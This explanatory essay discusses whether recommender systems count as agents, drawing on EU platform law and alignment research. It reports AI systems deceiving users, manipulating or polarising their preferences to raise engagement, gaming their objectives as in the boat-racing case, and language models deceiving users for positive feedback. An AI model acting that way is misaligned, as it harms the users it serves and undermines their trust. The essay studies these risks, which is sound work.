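Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that is not based on profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as her interests or behaviour. A platform counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has designated it as very large. Article 27 requires platforms that offer several versions of a feed to let users switch between them at any time, directly from the section where the feed appears.

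The law requires platforms to offer an unprofiled feed but not to make it the default, and many people keep the default, as most of Gauthier and colleagues' participants on X had done. An unprofiled feed may also optimise engagement. A platform could show everyone the videos with the most watch time site-wide, without using any data about Ana. She could switch between feeds, but her clicks would not noticeably change the unprofiled one, so by Sharma and colleagues' measures she would have almost no influence within it. A chronological feed gives her more control, because she can choose whom to follow.

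The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being, but it doesn't ban addictive design by name. TikTok committed to withdrawing from the EU a programme that rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos, and the Commission made that commitment legally binding in August 2024.

In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the law. It objected to infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and suggested changes such as effective screen-time breaks. TikTok rejected the finding and has a right to respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

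Autoplay was also one of the features that Lukoff and colleagues' participants most often blamed for a loss of control, but their answers don't show how much time it adds. TikTok could measure autoplay's effect by turning it off for a random group of users, then asking that group and a group that kept it whether they had stayed longer than they meant to.

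## Whether a recommender is itself an agent

An autoplay timer can keep a viewer up late, but few people would call it an agent. The recommender that picks the next video is a harder case, partly because "the recommender" can mean several things. It can mean a ranking model that engineers trained once, the same model retrained every day on new logs, a system trained by reinforcement learning to raise engagement over a long horizon, or the whole company, which keeps whichever version wins its A/B tests.

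### Goals that help with prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as an agent when assuming that it has goals and beliefs helps us predict it. That assumption helps only a little with the fixed ranker. Someone who assumes it wants Ana to click will predict its slates fairly well, but so will someone who knows that it sorts videos by the predicted chance of a click.

Assuming that the recommender is an agent helps much more with the political recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained. It showed left-wing users a run of right-wing articles that they rarely clicked on. This makes sense if the system's goal is to collect the most clicks by the end of the session, but not if it is giving people what they like.

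The retrained ranker falls between these two. If we assume that it has a narrow goal, clicks on the present item, we can predict that its slates will follow Ana's tastes as they change. We would be wrong to assume a broader goal, such as her total viewing this month, because we would then expect it to sometimes give up a click today to get more later. People already predict what companies will do by assuming that they have goals.

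A weakness of this test is that the answer depends on who is predicting. An engineer who can read the code gains less from assuming the recommender has goals than Ana does.

### Adapting to different effects

Kenton and colleagues test for agency by asking whether a system would have adopted a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. This excludes things that do a job by accident, such as a rock that blocks a pipe because it happens to fit. The rock wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider. The test also excludes an ordinary thermostat, which would carry on as before if somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat passes only when we count the design process as part of the system, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known how the heater would behave.

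A fixed ranker fails for the same reason, and so does a reinforcement learner after engineers freeze its policy. Training and retraining both pass, but passing doesn't show that a system tries to change anyone. Suppose again that Ana's taste is 0.6 for cookery and 0.5 for politics, and that one political video raises her taste for politics to 0.9 for the evening. The retrained ranker opens with cookery. It occasionally shows a political video as an experiment, and it learns from the logs that people who have just watched one are keen on another, so it starts to follow each political video with a second. If political videos didn't change people's tastes, it would go back to cookery after each one.

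The ranker's policy thus depends on how its videos affect Ana, but it never shows her political videos to change her. A long-horizon learner would show her political videos first, and would stop if they no longer changed her. To tell the two systems apart, researchers have to ask whether the particular choice that causes the change depends on the change.

Kenton and colleagues also use their test to question a proposed safeguard, which is to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from a user's original opinions. Engineers usually build such models from past data, in which posts may have changed people's minds before they clicked. If people began to react differently to posts, the predictions would change and so would the recommendations. The system might therefore still influence opinions in a goal-directed way, even though the usual diagram suggests that it has no incentive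 to.

### Degrees of agency

Chan and colleagues grade systems on four traits instead of dividing them into agents and non-agents. A fixed ranker scores fairly high on three. Nobody specifies the order of Ana's slate, nobody approves it before she sees it, and engineers trained the model on a measurable objective. The ranker lacks only the fourth trait, long-term planning. Retraining may add a little agency, since some training procedures, as Chan and colleagues accept, lead simple predictive algorithms to shift users' interests instead of predicting them better.

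A long-horizon learner has all four traits. In 2023, Chan and colleagues listed Meta, YouTube and Spotify among the companies that had deployed recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers designed the traits only for algorithms, so the traits don't apply to a company as a whole.

### Steering as agency

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, treat recommenders as a standard example of an agent. They define an intelligent software agent as a program that has a model of its environment, uses the model to choose actions that serve its goals, and learns from the results. In this case, Ana is part of the environment. The program picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

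EU(a, s) = sum over s′ of P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

Here s is the present situation and s′ is one that might follow. P is the program's estimate of how likely s′ is after action a, and U is the value the program assigns to that outcome, for instance 1 if Ana clicks and 0 if she doesn't. Because U depends on what Ana does, the program can get a higher U by steering her.

Burr and colleagues distinguish several ways a program can steer a user. Coercion restricts her options, as when she can't skip a promotional video. Deception misleads her about what an option is worth, as clickbait does. In trading, the program offers her something that benefits them both. Nudging exploits her mental shortcuts without misrepresenting anything, for example by using social pressure to get her to share a post. The program doesn't need to work out these methods in advance, because an effective one can be found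 by chance through A/B testing or machine learning and then reused.

The retrained ranker and the long-horizon learner both meet this definition, but the fixed ranker does not, because it no longer learns. A company isn't a program, but Burr and colleagues start from a general model in which an agent can be social, or a mixture of people and software.

This definition is too broad to be much help in understanding induced preference shifts, because picking the video Ana is most likely to click on counts as steering even if her tastes stay the same. Burr and colleagues discuss lasting changes in users' beliefs and tastes separately, as "second-order effects" that may be unintentional.

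### Where the tests disagree

| Case | Do goals help to predict it? | Does it adapt to different effects? | How many of the four traits? | Does it learn to steer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed supervised ranker | A little | No | Three | No |
| Ranker under repeated retraining | Yes, if the goal is narrow | Yes, counting the training | Three, perhaps some of the fourth | Yes |
| Long-horizon reinforcement learner | Yes | Yes, until engineers freeze it | All four | Yes, while it keeps learning |
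| Company with its A/B tests | Yes | Yes | Doesn't apply | Yes, as a social agent |

The two tests give different results for a fixed ranker. Chan and colleagues consider how engineers built it and what it does without supervision, so by their test it keeps most of its agency after training stops. Kenton and colleagues consider whether it can still adapt, which it can't. This difference matters less to a user than it seems to, because a frozen policy that learned to open with politics keeps doing so even if it is no longer an agent by the second test.

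In practice, platforms retrain their models often and choose between versions with A/B tests, so the second and fourth rows describe them better than the first. The company is also the case where agency is easiest to miss when an analyst examines the parts separately. Kenton and colleagues give a parallel from reinforcement learning. In one common design, one component, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic is trained only to predict accurately, so an analyst who treated it as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. Treating the two components as one agent reveals the incentive to do so.

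A company can have a similar structure, because its A/B tests can favour habit-forming rankers even though each ranker only predicts the next click. Unlike everything else in the table, a company has staff who can notice the effect and decide to stop.

### Do recommenders plan?

Rohin Shah doubts that recommenders have the kind of agency that worries AI safety researchers. He thinks the core of the alignment problem is a system that acts deliberately and makes plans in new situations, which recommenders don't do. He therefore expected that work on recommenders would help little with more advanced AI.

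Ivan Vendrov thought this was their real disagreement. He replied that a small but growing share of recommenders are trained by reinforcement learning and can carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. He added that, unlike the toy environments common in alignment research, the world around recommenders keeps changing, so they constantly face new situations. Shah asked how he knew. In most cases Shah knew of, systems trained this way seemed better understood as repeating what had worked in the past. He said a few of the largest, such as the board-game system AlphaZero, might be exceptions.

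The published systems mostly support Shah's view. A recommender constantly produces new sequences, but it can do so just because Ana's history and the catalogue have changed. YouTube's 2018 system and Facebook's notification policy learned from logs which actions tended to be rewarded, then applied what they had learned. RecoMind's policy trained on simulated users, but it did so before launch. Kuaishou's re-ranker comes closest to planning while in use, because it compares about 70 lists before picking one, but it doesn't evaluate anything beyond the end of the list.

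However, a system can learn to exploit people without planning in Shah's sense. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender only looked up stored values and couldn't reason about unfamiliar situations, yet it learned to polarise simulated users. So although Shah's argument is a good reason to doubt that recommenders can teach us much about advanced planners, it is a weak reason to think they can't learn to change people.

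### Partial agency

Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019), a series of posts on AI alignment, describes systems that pursue a goal through some of their effects and ignore others. The opening post, also called *Partial Agency*, discusses a predictor that could reduce its errors by improving its beliefs or by making the world fit them. We want it only to improve its beliefs, and training mostly seems to produce predictors that do only that, but it isn't obvious why.

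Suppose a neural network predicts what Ana will watch today and tomorrow. Giving a slightly worse answer today would add 0.1 to its error, but could make her so predictable that tomorrow's error falls by 1, for a total reduction of 0.9. However, supervised training adjusts the network one prediction at a time. Today's error weakens the parts of the network that gave the manipulative answer, while tomorrow's success strengthens whichever parts made the easy prediction. Demski compares the parts that made the easy prediction to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without being penalised for the error it adds. The manipulative parts are penalised each time and tend to disappear.

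Manipulation could survive if the same parts happened to do both jobs, though Demski thinks this would be fragile. Reinforcement learning is different because it explicitly credits earlier actions with later rewards. Even so, Demski suggests that learning tends to produce partial agency by default. A system has to repeat similar episodes and get feedback in order to learn, and it is not rewarded for effects outside the episode. He calls these very rough intuitions and says the concept of partial agency is probably confused.

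The argument's main limit for recommenders is that it covers only training within one network. If an outer process compares whole networks, the manipulative one scores 0.9 higher, regardless of which part produced the gain. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues are consistent with this. Predictors trained alone didn't manipulate the numbers they were predicting, but those in large populations often did when the best-scoring ones replaced the worst. A/B tests also compare whole systems, so each ranker's partial agency does little to stop a company's tests from selecting a manipulative system.

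### YouTube as a Predict-O-Matic

The same series contains a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a machine that answers questions by making predictions. People act on the answers, so the machine could become more accurate by making self-fulfilling prophecies or by making people and events easier to predict.

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, applied this idea to YouTube when he discussed the views of Lê Nguyên Hoang. Hoang was a leading researcher on Tournesol, a project that collects people's comparisons of YouTube videos to align recommendations with their judgements. He believed that YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level ability, within about ten years. Shimi thought this less likely but no longer dismissed it.

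Shimi argued that rewarding a system for time spent on videos could create the same incentives as rewarding it for accurate predictions. Such a system might, for example, show many people a video saying that a share price is about to collapse, which would lead them to sell and make the price collapse. A recommendation is a weak way to influence any one person, but Shimi thought YouTube's reach made up for this. By the company's own figures, two billion people watched a billion hours a day, and 70% of that viewing came from recommendations.

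One objection was that engineers usually score models on past data, which the models can't affect, so a self-fulfilling prediction doesn't improve a model's score. On this view, YouTube recommended polarising videos simply because one such video might lead somebody to watch many more. Another participant replied that this is enough to cause trouble, since the system could learn which video polarises which viewer without modelling society as a whole.

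Another objection was cost. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, cost about six cents per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while YouTube's creators earned perhaps one to three cents per ad view. The commenter estimated that making YouTube's model 100 times larger would be profitable only if revenue rose about thirtyfold, but became less sure while writing this down.

The same commenter also argued that YouTube wasn't trying to build AGI, so a company that was would get there first. This objection has held up best. Google developed the Gemini models for general use, and in PLUM, YouTube then adapted one to recommend videos. A recommender can therefore get general abilities from a model built for other purposes, instead of having to learn them from clicks.

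### Agency and power

A system's agency is a poor guide to how much it can affect people. A chess program chooses every move for its effect on the game but has no influence outside it. Power, including what Hardt and colleagues call performative power, depends on how much a system's available actions could change people, regardless of how it chooses among them.

A narrow action space rules out many harmful acts. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) contrasts chatbots, which often cause harm when people act on what they write, with more agentic systems that can cause harm directly, for example by hacking websites. A chatbot might write malicious code for somebody to run, but a recommender can neither write nor run such code. It is also poorly equipped to seek power. Chan and colleagues mention money as something that would help an agent pursue almost any goal, but a program that can only output slates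 cannot earn or spend it.

Selection can still have large effects when a system repeats it across many people. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Setting a price is hardly a wider choice than ordering a list, and no single price would have looked dangerous. A platform that shows someone 400 videos a day makes about 146,000 selections a year for that person. If a ranking change gave one user in a thousand a new habit, it would affect 400,000 people on a platform with 400 million users, though most of them would know nobody else affected.

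Chan and colleagues argue that factory robots lack agency, even if they run for long periods without an operator, because their actions affect only the product they are making. A recommender's output is about as restricted as a robot's, but it affects what people believe and what creators make.

Much of this power belongs to the people who run the platform. If X's staff doubled the weight on replies, they could change what millions of people see without making the ranker any more agentic. Concerns about a few companies having too much influence therefore apply even to myopic rankers that work as their operators intend.

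### From recommenders to more capable systems

Russell uses recommenders as a warning about advanced AI. He argues that if simple algorithms have already changed people to earn more clicks, a really intelligent algorithm with a badly chosen objective could do far more damage. Some steps of this argument apply to more capable systems better than others.

The claim that objectives leave out things people value carries over best, because it doesn't depend on the action space or the horizon. In one well-known case, a system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game drove in circles and never finished the race. Greater capability may make the problem worse. Chan and colleagues cite research in which larger models, or models trained for longer, abruptly began to exploit flaws in their objectives more, because they were better at finding unexpected ways to score.

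However capable a system is, it usually gains from changing people's preferences only if it optimises for more than the next click. A system trained only to win the next click could still deceive a user when that gets the click. Language models trained on user feedback have similarly deceived users when doing so earned immediate positive feedback.

A system also has to learn that changing people increases engagement, and greater capability would help a great deal with this. Current recommenders learn mainly from noisy records of what earlier recommenders showed. A system with a good general understanding of people might guess which videos would hook Ana without testing them on thousands of other people. So if a simple recommender fails to find a manipulative strategy, that is only weak evidence that a more capable one would fail.

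The amount of damage depends heavily on the action space. In the earlier example with two series, even a recommender that was certain to convert Ana with its first episode of B could get at most 143 minutes of viewing from her, 8 from that episode and 15 from each of the other nine. Extra intelligence can't raise that limit, but extra actions could, such as writing a new series for her or sending her messages at work.

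Russell's starting example is also weaker than the general argument. In an online discussion of the video *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?*, one participant suggested that his claim doesn't require the algorithm to intend anything. Training selects whichever model scores best, and that model may happen to be one that changes people's preferences. Another participant proposed a test close to the one devised by Kenton and colleagues, asking whether training would select a model that showed less extreme political content if such content didn't make people's views more predictable. They guessed that it would select the same model, because extreme content also gets clicks immediately. If so, even a feed full of extreme videos wouldn't show that the algorithm benefits from changing people's views.

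Shah is more sceptical. Somebody argued that social media companies had an obvious incentive to spend billions on reinforcement learning that keeps people on their platforms. Shah replied that this incentive was enough to raise the hypothesis that they do so, but not to conclude that it was likely, and that the data he had seen didn't seem to support it.

Russell could be wrong about YouTube and still be right about more capable systems, since those may have longer horizons and far more ways to act. But the evidence for his warning then has to come mainly from experiments on such systems, because we can learn little about their behaviour from a recommender that can only order existing videos.
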